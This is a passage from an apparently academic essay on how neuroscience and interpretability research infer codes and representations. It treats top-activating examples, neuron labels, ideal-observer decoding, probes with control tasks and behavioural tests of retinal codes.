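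The method differs from a tuning experiment in two ways. First, the researcher does not vary one property while fixing the rest, so anything that often appears with dogs, such as grass or leads, remains a possible explanation for the unit's responses. Second, the researcher sees only the inputs that produce the largest responses, so a unit might respond moderately to thousands of pictures of other things without any of them reaching the top ten.

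The collection of inputs also acts as a context. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much can depend on it. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google. For each sentence, they took a vector of 768 activations from the model's final layer and treated each position as a neuron. Their 624,712 sentences came from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages chosen for a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

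The Quora sentences that most excited neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. With the model unchanged, the top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking something out, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had seen only the Quora results might have called neuron 221 a song-title neuron.

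Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether this was typical by asking annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, ranked by a randomly weighted sum of all 768 activations. The rest contained sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which source the sentences came from but not how the researchers had selected them.

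| How the ten sentences were selected | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one annotator found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources. Random directions, which training did not single out for any purpose, produced patterns as often as the neurons did. So a pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences is not evidence that the neuron has a special role in the model.

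The experiment was small, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. By a standard calculation, finding patterns in 20 of 25 sets is consistent with a true rate between about 61 and 91 per cent, so neurons could still be somewhat better or worse than random directions. The difference from random sentences is too large to be explained by the small sample.

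Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the strongest sentences in each source come from different regions too. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its vector. Second, BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. When one sentence about a song is far out in some direction, other sentences about songs are likely to be nearby, and an annotator sees a pattern even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. Third, people readily see patterns. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, and another found 0.56.

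They did not conclude that directions in BERT are meaningless. In another test, they sorted the sentences from each source into five bands by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often common words appeared in each band. For 1.9 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band in all four sources. If the bands were in random order, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million. This test is closer to a tuning curve because it uses the whole range of the neuron's activity. With it they found relations that hold across datasets and are hard to find by looking only at the top ten sentences.

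### Neurons that respond to several things

Neuron 221 may respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neuroscientists call this property mixed selectivity. *DUNE* (2026) describes examples in a small version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. One neuron responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. *NeuronScope* (2026) therefore treats the texts that activate a neuron most strongly as several groups, each with its own description.

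More descriptions may fit the strongest inputs better, but the problem with random directions remains, because the strongest sentences for a random direction could also fall into several neat groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic only if inputs that involve each of two concepts produce large activations and interventions on those activations affect the behaviour associated with both concepts. On this definition, lists of strongest inputs can suggest that a neuron is polysemantic but can't establish it.

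### How stable and specific recent labels are

Since 2021, researchers have automated most of this work. A program now chooses or writes the label, often for thousands of units, so researchers can measure how often the labels fail.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how much a label depends on the particular images used to find it. They describe labelling as a search for the concept, from a fixed list, that best matches the unit's activity on a sample of images. By luck, a poor concept may match well on the sample. If the measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ

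accuracy of the chosen label ≥ accuracy of the best label − 2r, where r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of images and |C| is the number of concepts on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, 2r is about 0.046. So with 95 per cent confidence, the chosen label is at most 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the best one on the list. With only 100 images, the margin would be 46 points, which is too large to be useful.

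In the simulations, accuracy took the fewest images to estimate reliably, but it can make a bad label look good. In one simulation, a unit is active for 5 per cent of images and a rare concept is present in 0.1 per cent. Accuracy is 95 per cent, mostly because in most images the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Yet the concept is present in fewer than 2 per cent of the images that activate the unit.

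Yan and colleagues also resampled the images 100 times, each time relabelling units in ResNet-50, an image classifier. NetDissect, which compares where in an image a unit is active with where a concept appears, gave more consistent labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model of images and text. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and abstract, including "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it sometimes found a concept that NetDissect had missed. These tests drew new samples from the same collection, and the formula also assumes that the images come independently from one fixed distribution. A label for neuron 221 could therefore fit repeated samples of Quora questions and still fail on novels.

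A stable label may also be wrong. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a unit for which nearly all the most strongly activating images show a spider in a web. Standard methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but one of its top five images shows a web with no spider. To separate the spider from the web, they paired each top image with the most similar image that activated the unit less than average. These comparison images contained spiders and insects but no webs. After subtracting what the two sets had in common, their method produced the label "spider web". This restores some of the control of a tuning experiment, because much of the scene stays the same while the unit's response changes.

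To check the labels, the researchers had an image generator make new pictures from each one and measured the unit's response. When the new method chose labels from a standard list, the resulting pictures drove units in ResNet-50 to only 34 per cent of their maximum on average, compared with 28 and 31 per cent for two methods that use just the images that activate a unit most strongly. On real images, the average correlation between a unit's activity and the presence of its labelled concept stayed below 0.29 for every method, so a typical label accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. The correlations may be low partly because of the model used to detect the concepts.

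The comparison images can also mislead. For a unit that responds to elephants, these images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what elephants share with other animals produced the label "elephant tree", a kind of plant. A weaker subtraction produced "African elephant". So the label depends on which alternatives the researcher compares, just as a tuning curve depends on which properties the experimenter varies.

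Labels can also fail when the same content is worded differently. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels for features of Gemma-3-27B, a larger language model, on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions. Another language model had written each feature's label from the examples that activated it most strongly. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the words.

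He selected features that fired both for an English sentence and for a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose labels described the content. Then he counted how often they failed to fire for other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Failures at layer 16 | Failures at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, not reworded | 16.6% | 15.4% |
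| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The meaning and the words were the same in the two Serbian versions, so neither can explain the difference. Karne suggests that the features work best for the forms of writing most common in the training data, though he did not test this directly.

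The selection inflated the results for English and Russian, because every feature had already fired for a version of the sentence in both languages. It favored neither Serbian alphabet over the other, so the comparison between those two is stronger evidence. Karne also read the features only at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each sentence, so a feature that fired only earlier would count as a failure. He notes that a more general feature may fire where the specific one does not, so the model may still retain the content when the label fails.

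## Evidence from decoding: an outside observer reads the activity

A researcher can start from a neural response and try to infer which stimulus caused it, rather than plotting responses to known stimuli. Success is direct evidence of a code in the technical sense, because an observer has inferred a property of the stimulus from the activity. But observers usually also have other information, which the brain may not have.

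### The ideal observer

The ideal observer sees a response r and chooses the stimulus s with the highest p(s|r), the probability of the stimulus given the response. Eyherabide (2016), in *Neural Stochastic Codes, Encoding and Decoding*, notes that this optimal decoder also goes by the name "ideal homunculus", after the little man who supposedly sits in the head and reads the signals. By Bayes' rule,

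p(s|r) = p(r|s) × p(s) / p(r)

The observer can ignore p(r) because it is the same for every stimulus, but needs to know how often each stimulus produces each response (the likelihoods p(r|s)) and how common each stimulus is (the prior p(s)). The observer also has to know when the trial begins and ends to tell which spikes belong to r.

Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes on average during a sound from the left and 26 during a sound from the right. (The numbers are invented.) The counts vary from trial to trial and follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For a count of n spikes, the likelihood of "right" divided by the likelihood of "left" is

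(26/20)ⁿ × e⁻⁶

This ratio exceeds 1 when n is greater than 6/ln(1.3), or about 22.9. If the two sounds are equally common, the observer should answer "right" for 23 spikes or more, and will be correct about 73 per cent of the time. If sounds from the left are nine times as common, the observer should answer "right" only for 32 spikes or more. Someone who always answers "left" would then be correct 90 per cent of the time, so Eyherabide measures how far the observer's accuracy exceeds that of the best guess made without the activity.

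Many experiments use a two-interval task instead. The listener hears both sounds in random order and reports which one came from the right. The ideal observer picks the interval with more spikes. A standard measure of how well two responses can be told apart is d′, the difference between their means divided by their typical standard deviation:

d′ = (26 − 20) / √((20 + 26)/2) = 6/√23 ≈ 1.25

The observer compares two noisy counts, so their variances add, and the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 81 per cent.

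Suppose the loudness also varies, and a loud sound doubles both averages, to 40 spikes for the left and 52 for the right. The observer still picks the interval with more spikes.

| Sound from the left | Sound from the right | Average spikes, left and right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | 20 and 26 | 81% |
| Loud | Loud | 40 and 52 | 89% |
| Quiet | Loud | 20 and 52 | Almost 100% |
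| Loud | Quiet | 40 and 26 | 4% |

When the sound from the left is louder, the observer is wrong nearly every time. If all four combinations are equally common, accuracy falls to about 69 per cent. The rule for single sounds does worse because almost every loud sound produces at least 23 spikes, so the observer answers "right" to all of them and is correct half the time. An observer who knows that a sound is loud can raise the threshold to 46 spikes and answer correctly more often than with quiet sounds.

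The experimenter who fixed the loudness therefore supplied part of the answer. Eyherabide allows for this kind of problem by distinguishing the responses used to build a decoder from those it operates on. He shows that a mismatch between them doesn't always matter, because a decoder built from degraded descriptions of the responses can sometimes work optimally on better ones. In the loudness example, the mismatch matters a great deal, because a loud sound from the left looks like a sound from the right.

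### Locating a sound with one neuron

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, and animals use this interaural time difference to locate the sound. *Microseconds Matter* (Carr and MacLeod, 2010) gives the useful range as about 600 microseconds for humans and 150 for gerbils, whose heads are smaller. Humans can distinguish two sounds that are only about 2 degrees apart. All animals that locate sounds this way detect differences of tens of microseconds, although a single spike can last a thousand microseconds or more.

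Some neurons in the auditory pathway respond to the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears, firing more for some differences than for others. Skottun (1998) and Shackleton and colleagues (2003) claimed that an ideal observer who counts the spikes of one well-chosen neuron of this kind can distinguish time differences about as small as a human listener can. This seems to suggest that the brain could locate sounds using very few neurons.

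Brette objected that this observer relies on a great deal that is not in the neuron's activity. In a two-interval task, the observer must store the first spike count until the second is complete, and ignore the spikes that the neuron fires before, between and after the sounds. It must also know when each sound starts, which direction makes this neuron fire more, and that only the time difference has changed. That last assumption failed in the loudness example. Outside the laboratory, sounds can also differ in pitch, and other sounds and echoes may overlap with them.

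Researchers still calculate thresholds in this way. A common shortcut uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the response changes relative to its noise. For Poisson counts with an average of f(x), it is f′(x)²/f(x), where f′(x) is the slope of the tuning curve. The threshold, the smallest change that gives a d′ of 1, is roughly one divided by the square root of the Fisher information. If the invented neuron's average rises steadily from 20 to 26 spikes over a 60-microsecond increase in the time difference, the slope is 0.1 spikes per microsecond. At an average of 23 spikes, the threshold is √23/0.1, or about 48 microseconds.

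*Developmental auditory deprivation in one ear impairs brainstem binaural processing* applies this method to another cue, the difference in sound level between the ears. The experimenters recorded from single neurons in the inferior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, while playing a tone at the frequency each neuron was most sensitive to. They kept the level fixed at the ear opposite the recording site and varied it at the other ear in 5-decibel steps. They then computed a threshold at each point on the neuron's curve and took the lowest as the neuron's just-noticeable difference.

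This procedure is sensible for their purpose, which was to find out whether early hearing loss in one ear impairs the neurons. They applied the same ideal observer to neurons from affected and unaffected animals, so the knowledge built into it can't explain a difference between the groups. The thresholds are harder to interpret as measures of what an animal could hear with one neuron, because when a real sound gets louder, its level rises at both ears, including the one where the experimenters kept it constant.

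### From a neuron's threshold to a listener's

Even if a neuron matches a listener perfectly, we need a further assumption to conclude anything about hearing. In a 1984 paper titled "Linking Propositions", the vision scientist Davida Teller used that term for assumptions that connect statements about neural activity with statements about perception. She thought researchers should state them openly.

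It is hard to deny that if two stimuli produce identical activity at a stage through which all the relevant signals pass, a person can't tell them apart, since later stages receive nothing that could distinguish them. It follows that if the person can distinguish two stimuli, the activity at that stage must differ. The argument from the ideal observer makes the reverse inference, from a difference in activity to the conclusion that the person can, or at least could, perceive the difference. But later stages might discard the difference, as the brain of Wilson's locust apparently does with the signals about its wings. The argument therefore also needs the premise that later stages preserve the difference, which Teller called the "nothing mucks it up" proviso.

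The ideal observer sets an upper limit on what an experimenter can do with the recorded spikes and some knowledge of the experiment, not on what the brain can do. The brain may do better because it has many other neurons, some of which vary with loudness and could correct for it. It may also do worse, because the experimenter doesn't give it a table of likelihoods or tell it when the trial starts. A listener's threshold might match a single neuron's because the brain relies on its most sensitive neurons, or because it combines thousands of neurons inefficiently. A single match can't separate these possibilities, but comparing decoders with behaviour over many conditions can help.

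The brain also may not need to estimate the stimulus at all. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that most decoders run in the wrong direction to be models of the brain, because they map activity back to the stimulus while the brain maps activity on to movement. A gerbil turning towards a rustle has to move its neck by the right amount, and it could do that without any later neuron computing the time difference the experimenter set.

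### Training a probe

Probes apply the same method to artificial networks, where the recordings are much better. Researchers can read every activation, and if they run the network without randomness, the same input always gives the same activations. The ideal observer's likelihoods are still unknown, so the probe has to learn from examples how activations relate to the property being decoded.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that gives each word a vector depending on the sentence around it. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector, using 45 categories such as singular noun or adjective. Hewitt and Liang ran 39,832 labelled sentences through ELMo and recorded each word's vector at one layer. A linear probe multiplied this vector by a matrix of weights to produce a score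 for each category, and a standard function turned the scores into probabilities. Training adjusted the weights to make the correct category more probable. On sentences kept out of training, the probe was correct for 97.2 per cent of words.

This may not be good evidence that ELMo has learned grammar, because many English words nearly always belong to one category. A probe that recognised the word "the" from its vector could memorise that it is a determiner, and the grammatical knowledge would then be in the probe rather than in ELMo.

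Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random category, drawing common categories more often, and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so "table" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. They then trained a new probe of the same kind on these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random categories, so the probe had to identify each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

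| Probe | Part of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, reduced to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network that can compute nonlinear functions. With 1,000 hidden units, it was barely better than the linear probe at predicting parts of speech, but it memorised far more random labels. It also made some mistakes that the linear probe mostly avoided, such as labelling "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was combining separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, a combination that might not exist in ELMo.

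A more complex probe did better on a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. The most accurate default probe had two hidden layers and scored 93.9 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the simplest. Some information about sentence structure was apparently present in a form that the simplest probe could not extract.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can rely on it more there.

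### What a control task measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to using control tasks as that baseline. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training and assigns the most common label to new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. But memorising words is part of knowing a language, and it isn't obvious why a probe should be penalised for it. The random labels also remove the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time.

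*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random categories, 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper traced the contradiction to a hidden assumption that the activations contain nothing relevant to the control task, so any success on that task must come from the probe alone.

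Hewitt and Liang's figures count against that assumption. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe learned 71.2 per cent of the random labels from ELMo's first layer but only 65.2 per cent from its second. Since the probe was the same, the difference must come from the activations. To learn a random label, such as "adverb" for "table", the probe has to recognise the word, and some layers make this easier than others. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. A high value is evidence against one explanation of the probe's accuracy, that it memorised a label for each word, but does not rule out others.

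*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the labels follow from the activations in a simple way, the sender needs few bits. A probe that reaches high accuracy only by memorising thousands of cases requires many bits, because the description of the probe counts too. The measure penalises effort directly rather than comparing two accuracies, and it doesn't need a specially tuned probe.

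### Why activations contain no more than the input

Pimentel and colleagues had a more basic objection to probing, and it applies to any choice of probe. They treated a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property T, such as part of speech, and the activations R. A real probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average error, in bits, when it predicts the property from the activations. A probe with a smaller error gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the property.

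But then the answer is available without an experiment. The network computes R from the sentence S, and processing can't add information, so

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R)

Suppose also that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, which means that

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S)

If a network gives every sentence different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does, whether or not the network has learned any grammar. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though they set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Without the assumption, the activations could contain less information than the sentence, but not more.

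A network's activations carry no more information about the world than its inputs do, even when a probe can read something from them that the inputs don't mention. Given the words "the capital of Australia is", a language model may produce activations from which a probe can read "Canberra". But the words already determine that answer for an observer who knows geography, and mutual information is defined relative to an observer who knows every relevant regularity. The network saves a less knowledgeable reader the work of finding the answer.

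Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that probes can fail to extract information that, in theory, a vector contains. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without any vector. Their best probes reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Finnish it left more uncertainty than fastText did, 0.25 bits against 0.19. In theory this is impossible, because one can identify the word from BERT's vector and then look up its fixed vector, but the probes had too few examples to learn how to do this.

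A probe, and presumably a network, can make little use of information that is present but too hard to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study ease of extraction, but did not know how to define it.

### Whether a linear decoder can stand in for the brain

The usual reply is to allow only linear decoders, because a later neuron could compute a similar weighted sum and so read the property in one step. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that the later neuron must receive input from a sufficient portion of the pattern. Many neuroscientists call information that can be read this way "explicit". Pimentel and colleagues' result does not apply to this reply, because it concerns how much information there is, whereas linear decoders test the information's format.

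Brain-imaging studies often infer what the brain represents from what a classifier can decode. *Canonical template tracking* asserts that above-chance decoding "informs us of the *content* of brain representations". Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They grant that representations get their content at least partly from the information they carry, but object that researchers rarely know which information the classifier used.

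The main example is orientation in the primary visual cortex, where researchers already know a good deal about how neurons respond. Classifiers can decode orientation from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres wide, so it should blur together the much narrower columns of neurons that prefer different orientations. Decoding might work because each voxel happens to sample some orientations more than others, because of larger biases in the brain's map of the visual field, or because of responses to the edges of the picture. The classifier's accuracy is the same in each case, but only some of these explanations involve the activity that the brain uses to see orientation.

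Decoding accuracy is more clearly misleading for motion. Most neurons in the brain area V5/MT+ respond selectively to direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Yet Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65 per cent from V5/MT+. If decoding accuracy were a guide to representation, V5/MT+ would represent motion worse than the primary visual cortex does. Classifiers can also miss information that is present. In parts of the macaque brain that respond to faces, recordings from single neurons show information about whose face it is, but a classifier could not find it in the imaging data.

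Several of these problems are specific to imaging. Vilarroya (2013), in *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, lists four assumptions behind such studies, the first of which is that the blood signal reflects neural activity at all. No neuron receives voxels as input, so a classifier trained on them can't closely model a downstream neuron, however simple its arithmetic.

Recordings from individual neurons remove this difficulty, but training still gives the decoder whatever weights work best, and a real neuron may have quite different ones. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder with two inputs, the first containing a signal plus noise and the second only the same noise. The decoder recovers the signal by subtracting the second input from the first. A later neuron could do this too, but only if the right inhibitory connection exists. Linear decodability shows that suitable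 weights exist in principle.

Decoding can still provide evidence about the format of neural activity if the test is hard enough. Suppose a linear decoder distinguishes a photograph of a cat from a photograph of a dog. Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect this to work even with activity from the retina, because the two images differ in thousands of ways. Adding more photographs doesn't help if the decoder is trained and tested on the same ones. But if it learns from some cats and dogs and then succeeds with different cats and dogs, that is evidence that the activity separates the two categories. The retina's activity does not do this in any simple way. Even then, the decoder might depend on the shape of the ears or of the eyes. Researchers could find out which by testing it on artificial pictures that contain only some of these features.

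A linear probe resembles a later reader more closely in artificial networks, because a unit in the next layer often does begin by computing a weighted sum of activations. The weights can also be inspected. But the control tasks show that restricting probes to linear ones guarantees little. ELMo could not have learned to use categories that Hewitt and Liang made up after its training, yet a linear probe identified the correct category for 71.2 per cent of words. The probe was presumably reading word identity, which ELMo may well use, and had learned in its own training which category went with each word. A linear probe for truth could likewise be reading something that only correlates with truth in the researcher's statements.

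Linear decodability therefore supports the claim that a reader could obtain the property in one step if it had access to these activations and suitable weights. This is a reasonable meaning for "usable", but it does not imply that the property matters to the system. Baker and colleagues describe a rat in a maze whose brain carries linearly decodable details about the texture of the walls. If the rat only wants the food at the end, these details are useless for the task despite their convenient format.

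### Probing in 2025 and 2026

ELMo and BERT are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods developed to study them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task as Hewitt and Liang did, by assigning a random category to each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset and relabelling the data to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is roughly right in the technical sense of "encodes", although the property could be a close correlate of the one the researcher named. High selectivity isn't evidence that the activity encodes the property in the representational sense.

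Other recent work designs its controls around the shortcut a probe is most likely to use in the particular experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce a successful answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which removes any relation between a particular state and its success.

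The paper measures a probe's performance as the probability that it scores a successful state higher than an unsuccessful one. Real probes outperformed the shuffled-label controls by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes. Position alone can't explain this result, because the shuffling preserves the success rate at each position.

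In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model that chooses one route through a symbolic environment also has information about the routes it did not choose. The prompt describes the environment and so already contains this information, which means that finding it in the activations would mean little by itself. He therefore compared a probe of the activations with a baseline that received only the text and the model's choice. In the preregistered test on 293 pairs of cases, the probe scored 0.020 and the baseline 0.195.

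A follow-up exposed another shortcut, since a decoder that can identify the route the model chose can sometimes find the target among the remaining routes by elimination. Sion then constructed pairs of environments in which the correct answer differed but the model's choice and the activations that identified the candidate routes were identical. A decoder that uses only the choice and those activations must give the same answer in both environments, so it can't be right more than half the time. In the main condition, a probe of the model's activations reached 0.521, which was not significantly better than chance. Sion concluded only that his probe had not found the information, not that the model lacked it.

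Failures to decode need this caution because a probe can miss information for several reasons. Su and Zhang (2026) give a simple mathematical case in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. Suppose a property M is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the activation is M². An observer who sees an activation of 9 can infer that M is either 3 or −3, so the activation carries information about M, but no decoder of any complexity can recover the sign. If M follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the best guess for M is always zero, and a linear probe will find no correlation.

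A small sample can also hide a property. Su and Zhang tested whether a network's activations for drone videos contained the speed at which a drone approached or receded. Their best combined readout correlated with the true speed at only 0.08. They calculated that a correlation would have to be 0.599 for their test to detect it 80 per cent of the time, largely because many of the videos came from the same few flight programs and so were not independent. They checked this figure by adding artificial signals of known strength to the data. The test detected signals aligned with the readout about as often as expected, or more often, but missed signals orthogonal to it. The activations could therefore contain a moderate correlation with speed that this experiment was unlikely to detect.

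## Evidence from behaviour: whether the system uses what can be decoded

We cannot conclude that a system uses information just because a decoder can find it. A decoder's failure can be more informative. Suppose a mouse can distinguish striped pictures from grey ones, but no possible decoder can do this as well from the number of spikes in the mouse's optic nerve. The mouse must then be using something other than the number of spikes.

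### Ruling out a code

Brette objected that the ideal observer knows things that the brain may not. That extra knowledge helps this argument, because it can only improve the observer's guesses. The observer's score is therefore an upper limit on what any reader could achieve with the code. An animal that does better can't be relying on the code alone. If the observer does at least as well as the animal, the animal could be using the code, but we still have no evidence that it does.

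In *Strategies for Finding Neural Codes*, Nirenberg sets three conditions for the argument. The decoder must have activity from all the cells the animal uses, over as much time as the animal has, and it must extract information at least as well as the animal's brain. The condition about cells is the hardest to meet. A single neuron in the auditory pathway may do worse than a listener because the listener has thousands of others. But in the retina, all visual information passes to the brain through one layer of output neurons, the ganglion cells. The retina also works without feedback from the brain, so researchers can remove it and record from it in a dish.

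Jacobs, Fridman and colleagues (2009), in *Ruling out and ruling in neural codes*, used this approach to test three codes. They first trained eight mice to escape from a pool by swimming to a hidden platform. Two screens stood at one end of the pool, one showing a grating of light and dark bars and the other plain grey, and the platform was on the side of the grating. Each picture flashed eight times, for 300 milliseconds each time. The mice chose the correct side on more than 70 per cent of trials until the bars became finer than about 0.4 cycles per degree of visual angle.

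The researchers then showed the same pictures to isolated retinas and decoded the responses of as many ganglion cells as the picture would cover in a living mouse, an estimated 300 to 360. They used half the responses to estimate how likely each picture was to produce each response, and the other half to perform the task. Given the responses to both pictures, the decoder had to pick the one more likely to be a response to the grating.

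| Code | What the decoder takes into account | Performance compared with the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Spike count | How many spikes each cell fires during a flash | Much worse; above 70% only up to about 0.1 cycles per degree |
| Spike timing | When each spike occurs, as if a cell's spikes were independent of each other | Slightly worse |
| Temporal correlation | When each spike occurs and how long ago the same cell last fired | No significant difference |

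The spike count code also failed with counting windows of 50 or 100 milliseconds. Later processing can't add information about the picture, so no arrangement of neurons in the brain could make up the shortfall.

The timing and correlation decoders received the same spike times and differed only in what they assumed about the intervals between spikes. So the result for the timing code counts against decoders that ignore those intervals, not against spike times in general. Nirenberg calls the temporal correlation code a viable candidate but doesn't claim that the mouse uses it. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* warns that several codes may pass a test that only requires an animal to choose between two options. A task with many distinguishable stimuli would rule out more of these codes.

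Accuracy can be a better measure than mutual information for ruling out codes. Suppose that a mouse chooses correctly between two equally likely pictures on 75 per cent of trials, which requires at least 0.19 bits per trial. A hypothetical code reveals the picture with certainty on 28 per cent of trials and gives no clue on the rest, so it carries an average of 0.28 bits, which is more than enough by that measure. But even the best decoder would be right on only 64 per cent of trials, the 28 per cent plus half of the other 72, so the mouse can't be relying on this code alone. Nirenberg notes that failures of this kind can go undetected when codes are judged by mutual information, because an animal's choice doesn't preserve differences in certainty.

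The argument also depends on the decoder being optimal, because a suboptimal decoder could make a good code look inadequate. The decoders in the mouse study treated the cells' responses to a given picture as independent of each other. Nirenberg cites several studies in which this simplification made little or no difference. But Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020), in *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, found that in light about as dim as moonlight, decoding a group of ganglion cells as if their noise were independent gave worse results than decoding a single cell.

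Linear decoders in particular can underestimate the information in a system's activity. In *Closed-Loop Estimation of Retinal Network Sensitivity by Local Empirical Linearization*, a linear decoder of retinal activity performed very well but was still far from optimal. So even if a linear probe does worse than a language model's own answers, the probed layer could still be the source of those answers.

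An isolated retina may also behave differently from one in a swimming mouse. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that ganglion cells in awake mice generally fired at a high baseline rate, while many cells in isolated retinas are silent most of the time. The upper limit that Jacobs and colleagues calculated applies to the swimming mice only if this difference doesn't change how well the responses distinguish the pictures.

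### Neurons that match the animal

Researchers had often found that most neurons in the visual cortex were much less sensitive than the whole animal, but they had usually measured the neurons and the behaviour at different times, under different conditions, and often in different species. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, measured both on the same trials in three rhesus monkeys.

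On each trial, a monkey watched a cloud of flickering dots for two seconds and reported which of two opposite directions the dots were moving in. Some of the dots moved together, fewer than one in ten at typical thresholds, while the rest appeared at random. The researchers recorded from 216 neurons in MT, the motion-sensitive area also known as V5, and adjusted the size, speed and direction of the display to suit each neuron.

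Most neurons distinguished the two directions about as well as the monkey did. A single neuron's responses also usually accounted for how the monkey's accuracy rose as more dots moved in the same direction.

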